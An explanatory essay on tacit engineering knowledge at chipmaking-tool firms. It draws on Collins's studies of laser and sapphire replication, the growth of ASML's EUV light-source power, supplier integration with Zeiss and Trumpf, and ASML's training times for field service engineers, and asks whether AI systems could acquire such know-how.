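# Tacit engineering knowledge at semiconductor toolmakers, and whether AI systems could acquire it

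## Chipmaking tools and the kinds of knowledge needed to build them

Semiconductor toolmakers design and build the machines that factories use to make chips. The best known are ASML in the Netherlands; Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States; and Tokyo Electron in Japan. Their machines work to tolerances of a few nanometres or less (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), and the people who build and repair them rely partly on know-how that nobody has written down. An AI system that acquired this know-how might help an established toolmaker build machines faster, or help a newcomer build them at all.

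### The machines and the people who build them

A chip factory, or fab, builds chips in patterned layers on a silicon disc called a wafer. Deposition tools lay a thin film on the wafer, for instance by letting gases react on its surface. The fab coats the film with a light-sensitive material, the resist, and a lithography tool prints the layer's pattern into the resist with light. A chemical developer then washes away part of the resist, leaving some of the film bare. An etch tool removes the bare film, usually with a plasma, an electrically charged gas. Inspection and measurement tools look for defects and check that the lines are the right width and line up with the layer below. An advanced chip goes through these steps dozens of times, so one badly adjusted tool can ruin a chip even if all the others work correctly.

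Few firms make each type of tool. ASML is the only company that sells the most advanced lithography machines (Jacob, 2026, *AI demand for chipmaking tools may outpace supply in next 2 years*). These use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Nikon and Canon still sell machines that print with longer wavelengths. Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron compete in etch and deposition, and KLA leads in inspection.

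Several groups share the work at a toolmaker. Design engineers work out the optics, mechanics, electronics and software. Process engineers develop recipes, each of which sets the pressures, powers, gas flows and times for one step on the wafer. Assembly technicians put the modules together in clean rooms, align them and test them. Field service engineers install the finished machine in a customer's fab and keep it running for years. All of them record some of what they know in drawings, procedures, software and fault logs, but the knowledge they leave out is harder to acquire.

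### What people know and cannot tell

The missing part is usually called tacit knowledge, an idea that goes back to Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy. "We can know more than we can tell," he wrote in 1966. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) takes that line as its starting point. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people use but have not put, or cannot put, into words, drawings or software. Codified knowledge is know-how that someone has written down or built into software, so that others can use it without that person. A torque value in an assembly procedure is codified. So is a control program that corrects a stage's position, even if nobody on the shift can explain how it works.

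That definition covers both knowledge that people have not put into words and knowledge that they cannot, and the difference matters. Harry Collins, a British sociologist of science, later distinguished three kinds of tacit knowledge. Relational tacit knowledge could be told but has not been, because people keep it secret, do not realise that the other person lacks it, or have never noticed it themselves. For example, an assembler might tighten the bolts of a mounting in a certain order because any other order leaves a slight tilt, while the procedure gives only the torque. Somatic tacit knowledge lies in the body. Collins and Evans write in *Tacit Knowledge, Replication, Expertise, and Democracy* that people in science need it "to build or manipulate the experimental equipment"; in toolmaking it might be a technician's feel for when a vacuum seal has seated. Collective tacit knowledge lies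 in a group's shared practice, and people pick it up by taking part, such as a service team's sense of when a drifting sensor reading justifies stopping a machine that the customer badly wants to keep running.

More documentation could make relational knowledge explicit, if somebody noticed what was missing and paid for the writing. Documentation helps less with somatic knowledge, because a technician with a video and a force specification needs less practice but still has to practise. A robot with a force sensor, however, can use the specification directly. Collective knowledge is the hardest to document, because the practice keeps changing after the document is finished. Collins (1974) made a related point in *The TEA Set*, that a list of every past use of the letter x in algebra would not guide its use in the next equation.

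### A laser and a crystal

Collins's evidence comes from physicists who tried to copy one another's apparatus. The TEA (transversely excited atmospheric) laser gets high power from carbon dioxide at ordinary air pressure, where an electrical discharge would normally collapse into an arc. A Canadian defence laboratory announced it in 1970. The device was small and fairly cheap, and it was easy to tell whether a copy worked. Anyone who had built the simple version once could build it again in a few days. In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He interviewed their members in depth, and later visited the North American laboratories where the technique originated.

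Several people he spoke to had tried to build a laser from written sources alone, including preprints and internal reports, but none had succeeded. The laboratories that got a laser working had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with one whose laser already worked, and some had to go back after a first visit because their laser still failed. Twice, scientists told him of failed attempts to learn from somebody who had all the details but had never built one.

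In an interview for Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins explained one of the failures. People working from a circuit diagram naturally stood the big, heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the lead to the top electrode too long and its inductance (its resistance to a sudden change of current) too high for the laser to work. Anyone who had been to a working laboratory had seen the metal frame that held the capacitor up close to the electrode. Other builders took too much care over something that hardly mattered. One laboratory received equations for the curved shape of the electrodes, got the impression that the machining had to be very exact, and found the job impossible. Another British laboratory made a working laser with electrodes filed roughly from templates, and an American one did so with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

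A sceptic could question Collins's argument on several grounds. The length of a lead can be stated in one sentence. Collins's informants admitted that they withheld details from competitors, and a member of the Canadian laboratory said that one never publishes enough for others to repeat the work. A later journal article did include scale drawings, electrode coordinates, photographs and part numbers. One American university laboratory set out to build from it, but first telephoned its authors about the tolerances and then changed the electrode material. Collins published before the outcome was known. He also said that he had chosen a new experimental field because it suited his argument.

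The sceptic will find it harder to explain away the source laboratories' own ignorance of which features of their lasers mattered. At one of them, everybody had thought the inductance of a transformer was insignificant, but it turned out to be decisive, and only an experienced visitor from the Canadian laboratory spotted it. These scientists could not have written down what they did not know, however willing they were. The Canadians' commercial licensees, perhaps the closest case to toolmaking, received engineers' drawings and continuing consultancy.

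The second study concerns the measurement of an object's quality factor, Q, which expresses how slowly the object stops ringing once struck. Q is 2π times the energy stored in the vibration, divided by the energy lost in each cycle. At frequency f, the amplitude falls to about 37% of its starting value in Q/(πf) seconds. Physicists who build gravitational-wave detectors want mirrors with a high Q because they add less noise. For about 20 years, Vladimir Braginsky's group at Moscow State University had reported values of up to 4 × 10⁸ for sapphire at room temperature, but until the summer of 1999 nobody elsewhere had exceeded about 5 × 10⁷. At 40,000 vibrations a second, roughly the frequency of the samples, these values correspond to decay times of about 53 minutes and just under seven minutes.

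In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2001) followed a group at Glasgow University as it closed the gap with researchers in Moscow. The experimenter hangs a small sapphire cylinder in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, sets it ringing with an electric field and uses a laser to track how the vibration dies away. Energy that leaks into the thread, the clamp or the remaining air lowers the measured quality factor (Q), so most of the skill goes into the suspension. Members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow in 1998, and a Moscow physicist, whom Collins calls Checkhov, then worked for a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q. The Glasgow group then tried 20 suspensions over three weeks on a crystal that Checkhov had left behind, and reached only about 2 × 10⁷. When they wrote to him, he checked his notebooks and found that the crystal was not as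 good as he had told them. He returned in the summer of 1999 with another crystal, and after a week's work they measured more than 10⁸. One of the Glasgow physicists later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

The visits taught them several tricks. They replaced steel piano wire with fine Chinese silk, hung the crystal on a much shorter thread, and pumped the chamber down for about half as long in trial runs so that they could do more of them. They greased the thread with lard or by running it behind an ear. Only some people's skin gave the right grease, and the laboratory notebook recorded whose had gone on which thread. The group's leader thought the main lesson was patience. They had been accepting a figure once several runs in a morning agreed, whereas Checkhov would make tiny adjustments for days before he believed one.

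Some of the answer was already in print here too. The Moscow group's book, available in English since 1985, called a film of fat such as pork fat "important" and included a drawing of a crystal on a very short suspension. In July 1999 an Australian group briefly reported that it had replicated the result independently, using tungsten wire. Collins replies that a reader could easily take the drawing as schematic, and that no vocabulary exists for the right amount of lard. The experimenters judged the amount by looking at the band of grease left on the crystal.

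His own analysis concedes more to the sceptic than one might expect. In 2001 he was using an older list of five categories:

- concealed knowledge;
- mismatched salience, where the two parties attend to different variables;
- ostensive knowledge, which somebody has to point to or demonstrate;
- unrecognised knowledge, which neither party knows to be important;
- uncognised knowledge, such as a native speaker's grammar, which people use without knowing how.

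He found no knowledge of the last category in what passed between Moscow and Glasgow. Most of the rest fits what he later called relational knowledge. His proposed remedy was also a form of documentation. He suggested that papers record how many attempts the first success took, and how many a success still takes, so that readers know how long to keep trying.

Both studies support the claim that the groups Collins followed needed more than the existing documents, and learned the rest by spending time with someone who had done the work. They give little support to the stronger claim that such skill can never be written down. It is also unclear how far the findings apply to toolmakers, which have good reason to document their methods fully for their own staff, whereas rival laboratories had reason to withhold details. But a lithography machine has vastly more parts than a benchtop laser, which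 leaves many more details that could go unnoticed.

### What it would mean for an AI system to acquire the know-how

"Acquiring" know-how can mean at least three things, which claims about AI often conflate. Suppose an etch tool's results have begun to drift. An AI system might predict what an expert would do, using the tool's telemetry (the sensor readings, alarms and event logs it records as it runs) to name the part that the best service engineer would replace. The test is whether the system's answer matches the engineer's. The system might instead advise a less experienced technician on what to check and how, and the test is then whether the technician's repairs improve. Or it might do the work unaided, through software if the recipe needs changing or through a robot if the chamber has to be opened. The test is then whether the tool meets its specification again.

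Success in one sense does not guarantee success in another. A system can predict an expert's choice without offering any reason that a novice could use. Its predictions also repeat the expert's mistakes, and it has little basis for a prediction when a new machine fails in a way that no expert has seen. A system that advises a technician can leave the somatic part to the technician, but a system working unaided cannot. Cho and colleagues separated two of the senses in an experiment on mathematics tutoring. They gave the same guidance to a language model that answered pupils itself and to human novices who wrote their own answers.

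An unaided system might also do the job without acquiring the expert's knowledge. Collins points out that difficult procedures often become routine once somebody packages them in a "turnkey" device, which removes the need for the skill. A toolmaker could do this, with or without AI, by redesigning a module to align itself.

So the question has to be asked separately for each job. In which of these senses could an AI system acquire the know-how, from what material, and how quickly? Would the answer hold for a firm that has neither the machines nor the experts?

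The question arises now because demand for AI chips has outrun the supply of machines to make them. In June 2026, *ASML sees AI influencing every stage* (Vels, 2026) reported a talk in which ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, asked whether his company would be the bottleneck and answered that "there is a bottleneck", because nobody had built capacity at this scale and speed before. In July, ASML (2026) put its capacity for the year at around 65 standard EUV machines and around 130 immersion DUV machines, the older deep-ultraviolet type with water between lens and wafer, and planned to add 30% to both in 2027. On 14 October, ASML (2026) announced with its third-quarter results that planned supply would not fully meet demand in 2027 or 2028. Fouquet said that ASML's suppliers were not the limit, according to Khaleej Times' *ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond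 demand* (2026), and the first phase of a new site in Eindhoven will not be ready until 2029. In the meantime, the company is trying to assemble each machine faster. AI systems might help with that, and Vels reports that ASML already uses AI in designing its machines and in detecting anomalies during manufacturing, but gives no figure for the time saved. These accounts also do not separate a shortage of trained people from a shortage of factory space, and know-how can relieve only the first.

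## How the know-how for an EUV machine is divided among ASML, Zeiss, Trumpf and Cymer

ASML designs and sells the EUV machine and makes its parts work together, but other firms hold much of the know-how for building it. Zeiss, a German optics company, makes the mirrors. Cymer, a San Diego company that ASML bought in 2013, learned to make EUV light by firing a laser at molten tin, and Trumpf, a German maker of machine tools and lasers, makes the laser. Engineers at ASML and Cymer have published figures for the light source since its early days, which give some idea of how fast such know-how builds up.

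### From a drop of tin to a printed wafer

The light starts in the droplet generator, which ASML obtains from the United States. Gas pressure pushes molten tin through a filter, then through a nozzle a few micrometres wide (a micrometre is a thousandth of a millimetre). Vibration breaks the jet into tiny drops, and about a hundred of these merge in flight to form each droplet that the laser will hit. *Light sources for high-volume manufacturing EUV lithography* (Fomenkov, Brandt and colleagues, 2017), a review by Cymer and ASML engineers, reports that the droplets are 20 to 30 micrometres across, arrive at a rate of about 50,000 per second, and vary in position by less than 2 micrometres. Once the engineers could produce such a stream, they had to learn to keep it going for weeks. The review attributes most of that progress to better materials and to keeping the tin free of contamination.

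Trumpf's carbon dioxide laser usually stands on the floor below the machine. A small seed laser produces each pulse, and four amplifiers in a row strengthen it. A weak pre-pulse first spreads each tin droplet into a target about 400 micrometres wide, roughly the width of the main beam, and the main pulse then turns the tin into a plasma that gives off EUV light. Much of the skill is in amplifying the pulses. Stray reflections can set off the amplifiers early and drain energy meant for the pulse, so the engineers had to find out how to isolate the stages from one another.

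A bowl-shaped mirror called the collector gathers the light and sends it to the intermediate focus, the point where it leaves the source and enters the rest of the machine. Ordinary mirrors absorb EUV light, so EUV mirrors carry up to 100 alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, each a few nanometres thick, whose faint reflections add up. Light strikes the curved collector at different angles, so the layers must vary in thickness across its surface. Fraunhofer IOF, a research institute in Jena, developed the coating for early collectors under contract to Cymer. Feigl's *Collector Mirrors for EUV Lithography* gives the tolerance as 0.015 nanometres, a small fraction of the width of an atom, at every point of a mirror more than 660 millimetres across. Feigl now runs optiX fab, a Jena company that coats EUV mirrors, according to Bühler's *optiX fab*. The know-how for at least one step is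 therefore held outside the four firms.

Zeiss makes the two sets of mirrors that carry the light from the source to the wafer. The illumination system shapes the light and directs it onto the mask, which is also a mirror and carries the chip's pattern. The projection optics then shrink that pattern onto the wafer. Zeiss's *The light behind the digital age* gives the number of parts as 15,000 in the illumination system and around 20,000 in the projection optics. If one of the mirrors were as large as Germany, its highest bump would be about 0.1 millimetres high. Each mirror reflects no more than about 70% of the light, and after ten reflections only about 2% is left.

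To get a mirror this smooth, Zeiss polishes it with robots, corrects the surface with ion beams and measures it again. Reimann (2023), in a talk on Zeiss's optics, presented these steps as a single unit, which makes sense because Zeiss can't correct an error that it hasn't measured. Peter Kürz, who took over Zeiss's EUV programme in 1999, says in World of Photonics' *Hitting a golf ball on the moon* that measuring the mirrors "was and still is a huge challenge". For the newest generation, Zeiss planned to measure them in vacuum tubes five metres in diameter, because moving air and sound would spoil the measurements. One such mirror takes more than a year to make. According to Zeiss's production pages, staff then fit the optics into their frames and adjust them to less than a micrometre, "either manually or with robotic assistance".

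ASML is mainly responsible for the last step, in which one stage carries the mask and another carries the wafer, and the two must move in sync while the light scans across them. Zeiss makes the rigid blocks that keep mask and wafer aligned. Fomenkov (2019), in *EUV Source for Lithography in HVM*, a set of slides by a senior ASML engineer, gives the allowed error between one printed layer and the next as less than 1.4 nanometres on a single machine and less than 2 nanometres between machines. ASML also had to learn to keep the machine clean, because a particle on the mask can spoil every chip printed from it. By early 2019 it had reduced the rate to about one new particle per 10,000 wafers. Fomenkov attributes the improvement to cleaner parts, a curtain of hydrogen gas, cleaning inside the machine and the factory's "way-of-working", which presumably means the habits of the people who assemble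 the machine.

### Ten watts to a thousand

Because the mirrors lose so much light, the power at the intermediate focus largely determines how many wafers a machine can print in an hour. Chipmakers wanted 125 wafers an hour, which took about 250 watts. When Cymer shipped its first source to ASML in July 2009, Laser Focus World's *Cymer and ASML ship first EUV source that could extend Moore's law* (2009) reported that Cymer had reached 75 watts. More than three years later, the sources in customers' fabs produced up to 11 watts, enough for seven wafers an hour, according to CDRinfo's *ASML to Buy Cymer to Accelerate Development Of EUV Technology*. In *Making EUV* (Hofman, 2022), an ASML history, Jos Benschop, a senior vice president of technology at the company, recalls customers publicly comparing its old promises with the results.

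Fomenkov and colleagues later used a stricter test for their own chart, counting only power that a source had held for at least an hour while exposing the wafer evenly. The table's figures up to 2016 come from their review, and those for 2018 and 2019 come from Fomenkov. The 2024 figure comes from Hummler, ASML's lead engineer for the source, and the two for 2026 come from van Gerven (2026), in *ASML hits 1,000 W in EUV source proof of concept*.

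| Date | Watts at intermediate focus | Where | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 10 | Customers' fabs | The passing droplet itself triggers the laser |
| 2011–2012 | 30 | Development | A seed laser sets the timing and shape of each pulse |
| 2013 | 50 | Development | A pre-pulse spreads the droplet |
| Mid-2014 | Over 40 | First NXE:3300 machines | Fourth amplifier; mirrors replace the lenses that focused the laser |
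| By about 2015 | 80, then 100 | Several sites, including customers' | Further tuning of the same design |
| Winter 2015–2016 | 210, for one hour | Development | Stronger seed system and amplifiers |
| 2018–2019 | 250 | Customers' fabs | Better isolation, tin shaping and control |
| 2024 | Over 500 | NXE:3800E machine | Better droplet generator, laser, collector and controls |
| February 2026 | 600 | Most powerful source in industrial use | Not stated |
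| February 2026 | 1,000 | Demonstration | 100,000 droplets a second, more laser power, new droplet shaping |

A simple relation from Fomenkov's slides makes it possible to see where the gain came from:

EUV power ∝ laser power on the tin × conversion efficiency × (1 − dose overhead)

Conversion efficiency is the share of the laser's energy that becomes usable EUV light. Dose overhead is the share of power that the controls hold in reserve to expose every part of the wafer equally. In 2011 the laser delivered about 8 kilowatts to the tin, with a conversion efficiency of about 0.8% and an overhead near 45%. When EUV output reached 250 watts, the figures were 21.5 kilowatts, 6% and 10%. Laser power had risen by a factor of 2.7, conversion efficiency by 7.5 and the share of power left after overhead by 1.6. Together these increases imply a 33-fold rise in EUV output, but the actual rise was 25-fold.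 Light lost on the way to the intermediate focus may account for the difference.

Conversion efficiency thus contributed more than the other two factors combined. It rose because the engineers learned what a droplet should look like when the main pulse arrives. A seed laser and amplifiers with no pre-pulse gave about 1%. Spreading the droplet with a pre-pulse raised that to 2.5%, better-shaped laser pulses raised it to about 4%, and a thinner, more cloud-like target took it past 5%. Without that knowledge, a competitor who bought a bigger laser in 2011 would have gained little from it.

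In *EUV light source engineers win Leibinger international award* (Wolff Zatezalo, 2021), an article on ASML's website, Alex Schafgans recalls struggling for nearly a month to get one millijoule of output with the new pre-pulse, after which his supervisor told him they would need five. The team later got stuck at 80 watts and spent about a year re-examining which parts of the source worked and why. New measurements on the module that isolates the seed laser led the team to the answer, and the prototype reached 160 watts one night just before Christmas. In an interview on Trumpf's website, an ASML representative says the two companies took that module from prototype to industrial product in nine months. A second change then brought the team past 200 watts. According to Wolff Zatezalo, the hardest period was the six months after that, when the team understood the science but still had to reach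 the target through "a series of engineering adjustments", which her article does not describe.

The power in customers' machines has grown by a factor of 2.4 in the roughly eight years since 2018, compared with 25 in the seven years before. The delay between laboratory and product also seems to have lengthened. In 2019 Fomenkov put it at about two years, and reported 500 watts on a development system that produced light only 3% of the time. A machine with that power followed about five years later. ASML's Michael Purvis said the demonstration of the 1,000-watt source met "all the same requirements that you could see at a customer", according to Techzine's *ASML achieves EUV breakthrough*, and a spokesperson told van Gerven that no obstacles remained to industrialising it. But Tom's Hardware's *ASML makes breakthrough in EUV chipmaking tech* reports another ASML spokesperson as saying that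 the droplet generator for the commercial version is still in development and will take years. ASML expects the faster machines around 2030.

### Problems that needed running machines

Engineers can demonstrate a light source's power in an hour, but studying how it wears takes much longer. Tin from the plasma settles on the collector and dulls it. The engineers fill the vessel with low-pressure hydrogen, which slows the fast tin ions and reacts with deposited tin to form stannane (SnH₄), a gas that the pumps can remove. Stannane can break down on its way out and redeposit the tin. Tin also builds up on the vessel walls, where it can drip onto the collector, block the light or change the gas flow. Engineers can study the problems caused by this buildup only by running a source for a long time, because a new, clean one doesn't have them.

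At 50,000 pulses a second, a billion pulses take about five and a half hours of continuous firing, and the 100 billion that later collectors survived take 23 days. On the NXE:3300B, which ran at 80 watts, the collector lost about 0.6% of its reflectivity per billion pulses. On the NXE:3400B, the loss was 0.15%, although the power had tripled. ASML simulates the plasma and the gas, and an engineer or an AI system could quickly simulate a new idea for protecting the collector. Confirming on a real machine that the idea works would still take weeks.

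Running many machines at once shortens that wait, and ASML got them into fabs early. *Laser Produced Plasma Light-source for EUVL* (Fomenkov, La Fontaine and colleagues, 2011) reports that six sources had shipped, four of which were at fabs making wafers. Those machines were far too slow for mass production, but chipmakers used them to develop their processes five to seven years before machines suitable for mass production existed. Fomenkov and colleagues say that more than ten sources at chipmakers' research sites helped to accumulate the "knowledge and know-how" for volume production. By 2019, droplet generators in the field ran for more than 700 hours on average, and sources were available more than 85% of the time over 13 weeks.

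Repair also improved with experience. Replacing a collector stopped an NXE:3300B for 120 hours and an NXE:3400B for 28. For the next model, ASML gave the vessel a separate door for the collector, aiming for less than eight hours, and removed the need to adjust the laser beam by hand. The redesign thus replaced a skill that technicians had needed, which Collins says often happens with difficult procedures. Learning from experience has since started again with High-NA, ASML's newest generation of EUV machine, which prints finer lines. ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) reports that Intel's production is supplying data to improve set-up and uptime.

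### Why parts that each work can fail together

*ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026) argues that the main difficulty is systems integration rather than the individual parts. Each subsystem has to meet its specifications while the others give off heat, vibration, contamination and electromagnetic interference.

In the light source, for example, a droplet generator may produce a perfect stream on a test bench with the laser off. In the machine, the plasma from one droplet pushes and distorts the next, and a spacing that met the specification turns out to be too small. Engineers can raise the gas pressure to make the droplets faster and farther apart, but the generator must then withstand the higher pressure. More hydrogen protects the collector better but also absorbs more EUV light, and engineers typically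 accept a loss of 20 to 30%. A stronger plasma also heats and thins the hydrogen, so the same collector may wear out sooner at higher power.

Someone then has to decide which specification should change. Gilli and colleagues describe ASML giving its suppliers specifications and refining them during development until the parts work together. Trumpf and ASML worked this way on the module that isolates the seed laser, and Zeiss and ASML developed a method for cleaning the mirrors inside the machine. The 1,000-watt source has led to another round of changes. Tom's Hardware lists a new debris collector, projection optics that pass more light, and new mask and wafer stages. Chipmakers' suppliers will also have to provide new resists and pellicles, the thin films that keep particles off the mask.

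This knowledge is collective in the ordinary sense that no one firm has all of it. It is less clear how much is collective in Collins's sense, where knowledge lies in a group's shared practice. Trumpf could send ASML a measurement of its beam, and ASML could send Zeiss a record of how much a stage vibrates. This is relational knowledge, which the other side lacks only until someone sends it. Knowing which part has margin to spare, or how far to trust another team's figures, comes closer to Collins's collective kind, because engineers learn it by working through failures together. Gilli and colleagues call systems integration "closer to art than to codified science", but give no example of an integration decision that the engineers could not have explained. If most of the knowledge turned out to be relational, and the firms agreed to share their test records, an AI system with access to all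 of them might find conflicts that no single team can see.

### Why ASML bought Cymer and part of Zeiss's business

ASML agreed to buy Cymer for 1.95 billion euros in October 2012 because the light source was holding back the whole machine. The optics had been the biggest worry at first, but Zeiss had dealt with them sooner than expected, according to Hofman. ASML and Cymer had already worked closely on the source for about a year, after it became clear how hard it would be to raise the power. The purchase put the source under the same management as the scanner, the part of the machine that holds the mirrors and stages. That probably made it easier to trade a change in one against a change in the other.

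Zeiss's mirrors already worked, so its case was different from Cymer's. ASML (2016) announced that it would pay 1 billion euros for 24.9% of Carl Zeiss SMT, Zeiss's semiconductor business. It would also contribute about 220 million euros to the business's research and about 540 million to its equipment and supply chain over six years. The money was for High-NA, which needed an entirely new optical system. ASML paid for Zeiss to extend its know-how but left Carl Zeiss SMT as part of Zeiss, whereas it had taken over the people at Cymer who were trying to solve the problem.

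### What the publications leave out

An outsider can learn much from what these firms have made public. Zeiss alone has filed more than 1,500 patents related to EUV. ASML described its three-pulse method for the 1,000-watt source, which shapes each droplet twice before the main pulse, in a patent application before any machine shipped with it. The 2017 review contains a block diagram of the source, a scale drawing, the droplets' size and speed, and the chemistry of the hydrogen cleaning. Just knowing that a pre-pulse helps could save someone starting today years of work.

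The omissions tend to be numbers or procedures that a builder would need. Fomenkov and colleagues say that materials science brought the most important advances in the droplet generator, but do not name a material. In his slides, Fomenkov notes that engineers optimise the shape and settings of each amplifier individually, but he does not give the settings. One chart of how well a collector keeps its reflectivity at 250 watts uses arbitrary units. Feigl gives the coating's thickness tolerance but not the process settings that achieve it. Similarly, a drawing can specify a finished mirror exactly without showing how many rounds of polishing and measuring the mirror needs, or when to stop.

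None of this shows that the missing knowledge is tacit in the strong sense. ASML has commercial reasons to keep settings secret, and many of them are surely on its servers. An outsider cannot tell a number that a company withholds from one that nobody has written down. The six months of engineering adjustments may be fully documented in test reports, or they may survive mostly in the engineers' memories. Only an AI system inside ASML could read whatever reports exist.

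### Could one person or one firm rebuild it?

Gilli and colleagues write that "no single individual possesses all the knowledge to reproduce an entire system". They count more than 100,000 components, or roughly 700,000 including those inside subsystems, from about 5,000 suppliers. Their claim is almost certainly true, but it is also true of airliners, which more than one company builds.

The claim about firms is harder to judge. No company builds the whole machine alone today, since even ASML buys its mirrors and lasers, but that does not prove that no company could learn to. Cymer's field provides some evidence against the claim. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* reports that the Japanese company Gigaphoton reached 43 watts in early 2014 and 118 watts in a ten-minute test late that year, around the time that Cymer's sources were climbing from 40 to 100 watts.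 The magazine warns that the firms measured under different conditions, but a second company had evidently learned much of what Cymer knew about making the light. The ten-minute test is little evidence of whether Gigaphoton's source could have run for months, and there Cymer had the advantage of machines in customers' fabs. Chinese groups are now trying to build the rest of the machine as well as the light source.

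Much of the evidence that the machine cannot be copied comes from people with an interest in the answer. ASML, Zeiss and Trumpf all benefit if customers and investors believe it, and they celebrate the difficulty in their company histories. Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli are academics, but both have consulted for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, and their article recommends export controls and measures to stop China recruiting engineers. Jorge Rocca of Colorado State University, who told Reuters that the 1,000-watt result required mastery of many technologies, has trained several ASML scientists. The technical figures also come from ASML and Cymer employees, but chipmakers' use of the machines provides a check. ASML's machines printed more EUV wafers between January 2018 and late 2019 than in the previous seven years combined, and chipmakers would probably not have run them at that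 rate if the light sources had not worked.

The best independent evidence is that nobody else sells an EUV machine, though that may be because the market is small as well as because the machines are hard to build. ASML recognised revenue on only 48 of them in 2025, according to *Trumpf and the Laser Inside Every EUV Machine* (Frontier | Winston, 2026), from a pseudonymous newsletter. A second supplier would have to recover years of development costs from a share of a market that size, while competing with a company whose machines were already running in customers' fabs.

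## How long engineers and technicians take to become competent

ASML has published several figures on the training of its field service engineers, which give some idea of how long people need to absorb a toolmaker's know-how.

### From the classroom to working alone

Brienna Hall joined ASML in about 2023 with a degree in materials science, knowing nothing about the company. *It's the Most Indispensable Machine in the World*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by To Vima, describes her training. She started with a month-long course in Taiwan called Fab Ready 1, where she learned the parts of the scanner, the light source and the laser that drives it. Back in Boise, Idaho, she trained on the job with the EUV machine in a research fab belonging to Micron, a memory-chip maker. She also spent months on Fab Ready 2 courses in Taiwan, San Diego and Germany. After nearly a year, ASML cleared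 her to work on the machine alone.

The courses include practice on real hardware. ASML (2020) announced a training centre in Tainan, Taiwan, with 14 trainers and live EUV modules in a clean room. A newer centre in Phoenix has 14 classrooms, a clean room and several machine modules, according to ASML (2025). Fouquet explains in Reuters' *ASML Launches Engineering Academy in Phoenix* (2025) that trainees there often work on old prototypes because finished machines are in such demand. Engineers who will service High-NA machines still train in the Netherlands. However, most training happens on the job, according to ASML's *Become a customer support engineer*.

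### What each grade does

ASML's *CS* advertisement for an EUV associate engineer in Tainan is open to people with no experience. Associates do routine maintenance and a fixed list of increasingly difficult service actions, from refilling the tin and changing pumps to replacing the collector. They follow written procedures, and a second person checks the key steps. The *CS* advertisement for the same grade on DUV machines limits associates to choosing "from learned options in comparable situations". Replacing a collector used to take days, so its place on an associate's list suggests that ASML has since turned much of that job into a procedure.

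Engineers at the next grade start with a year of on-the-job training in Kaohsiung, according to ASML's *EUV Field Service Engineer (F25)* advertisement. They handle planned and unplanned maintenance under limited supervision. They gather data on a fault, choose a first approach and decide whether to pass the problem to second-line support. They also help newer colleagues with their first tasks.

ASML's *Technical Support Engineer* advertisement describes second-line support engineers, who take on faults that the fab team could not solve, plan the sequence of steps in complex repairs and develop "best-known methods" for shift teams to follow. ASML strongly prefers applicants with at least two years' experience in EUV or the chip industry. Its *EUV Technical Support Engineer* advertisement, for specialists in the source vessel and the drive laser, raises the preference to three years. Trumpf's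 Martin Sauter says in *The reliability of our products is crucial* that Trumpf's own specialists do the 5% of laser repairs that ASML cannot.

The grades overlap in practice. ASML's advertised *Field Service Engineer* job in Phoenix is open to new graduates but includes installation and diagnosis, under the direction of a manager or senior engineer.

### Three months, a year or eighteen months

ASML's published training times differ mainly because they refer to different levels of competence. Reuters gives three to six months for simple maintenance, which fits the associate's routine tasks. Hall took nearly a year to start working alone. In 2020, ASML said it took 18 months to turn a novice into "a mature engineer who can work independently".

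The second and third figures are harder to reconcile, since both describe independent work. ASML may let an engineer do familiar repairs alone some months before it considers her able to handle most faults. Training may also have become faster after 2020, as ASML opened more centres. Or Hall may have learned quickly; a former professor calls her "an outstanding student" in Washington State Magazine's *Getting really technical* (2025).

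People probably learn to follow a procedure in a few months and to work alone in 12 to 18 months. Learning to diagnose difficult problems probably takes two or three years, though that estimate rests only on the experience ASML prefers in applicants. None of the figures comes with a pass rate or a description of the test, so it is hard to say how competent a "mature" engineer is.

### Other toolmakers, factories and polishing shops

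Comparable times are harder to find for people who service etch and deposition tools. According to an Applied Materials job advertisement, technicians carry out preventive maintenance and cleaning alone and help senior engineers with repairs, much as they do at ASML. ASM, which makes deposition tools, says in its advertisement that it expects senior field engineers to coach junior ones. Neither advertisement gives a training time. Lam Research has measured how much more cheaply senior process engineers develop an etch recipe than junior ones, but we cannot infer from the difference in cost how many years the senior engineers took to gain that advantage.

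For factory staff, the available figures are again the years of experience that employers look for. IamExpat's *First Line Technical Support employee fluent in English* advertises a job at an unnamed company in Veldhoven that builds NXE machines, ASML's EUV line. Engineers with bachelor's degrees calibrate and test each machine and solve the easy problems, while support engineers solve the difficult ones. Support engineers should preferably have three years' experience, but recent graduates can also apply. ASML's *Manufacturing* advertisement for a similar job on DUV machines in Taiwan specifies two to three years. Neither advertisement gives a figure for the assemblers who put the modules together.

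There is even less evidence on optics polishers. IO+'s *‘Craftsmanship is a mindset’* (2026) reports that a Dutch school for instrument makers has reached its limit of 400 students in Leiden and plans to reach 700 with partner colleges elsewhere. It describes a student judging a tolerance by touch, but not how long it takes to learn to do that reliably. Polishing an EUV mirror is also a different job, in which robots and ion beams do much of the polishing.

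### A warped cooling hose

A well-known example of what practice adds to the manual comes from the Wall Street Journal's visit to Boise. Micron had taken the machine out of production for two hours. Hall checked the service plan on her laptop, removed a cabinet door and squeezed inside. A blocked water line was keeping one hose from cooling properly, and she could feel by touch that it had warped slightly. If it had burst, a leak sensor would have stopped the machine. With a Micron official's permission, she drained the line into two hardware-shop buckets and replaced the hose.

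Gilli and colleagues use the story as evidence that diagnosis is often "embodied and intuitive". They leave out that ASML's engineers already knew the cooling circuit was under strain and had planned to deal with it at the next scheduled stop, three weeks later. Hall therefore learned something about how urgent the repair was from touching the hose, after other people or instruments had found the problem. She also fitted thermal sensors to the new hose, so the next engineer may get a warning without touching it. Nobody can say whether the old hose would have lasted three weeks, and one story is not enough to establish how often touch catches what the sensors miss.

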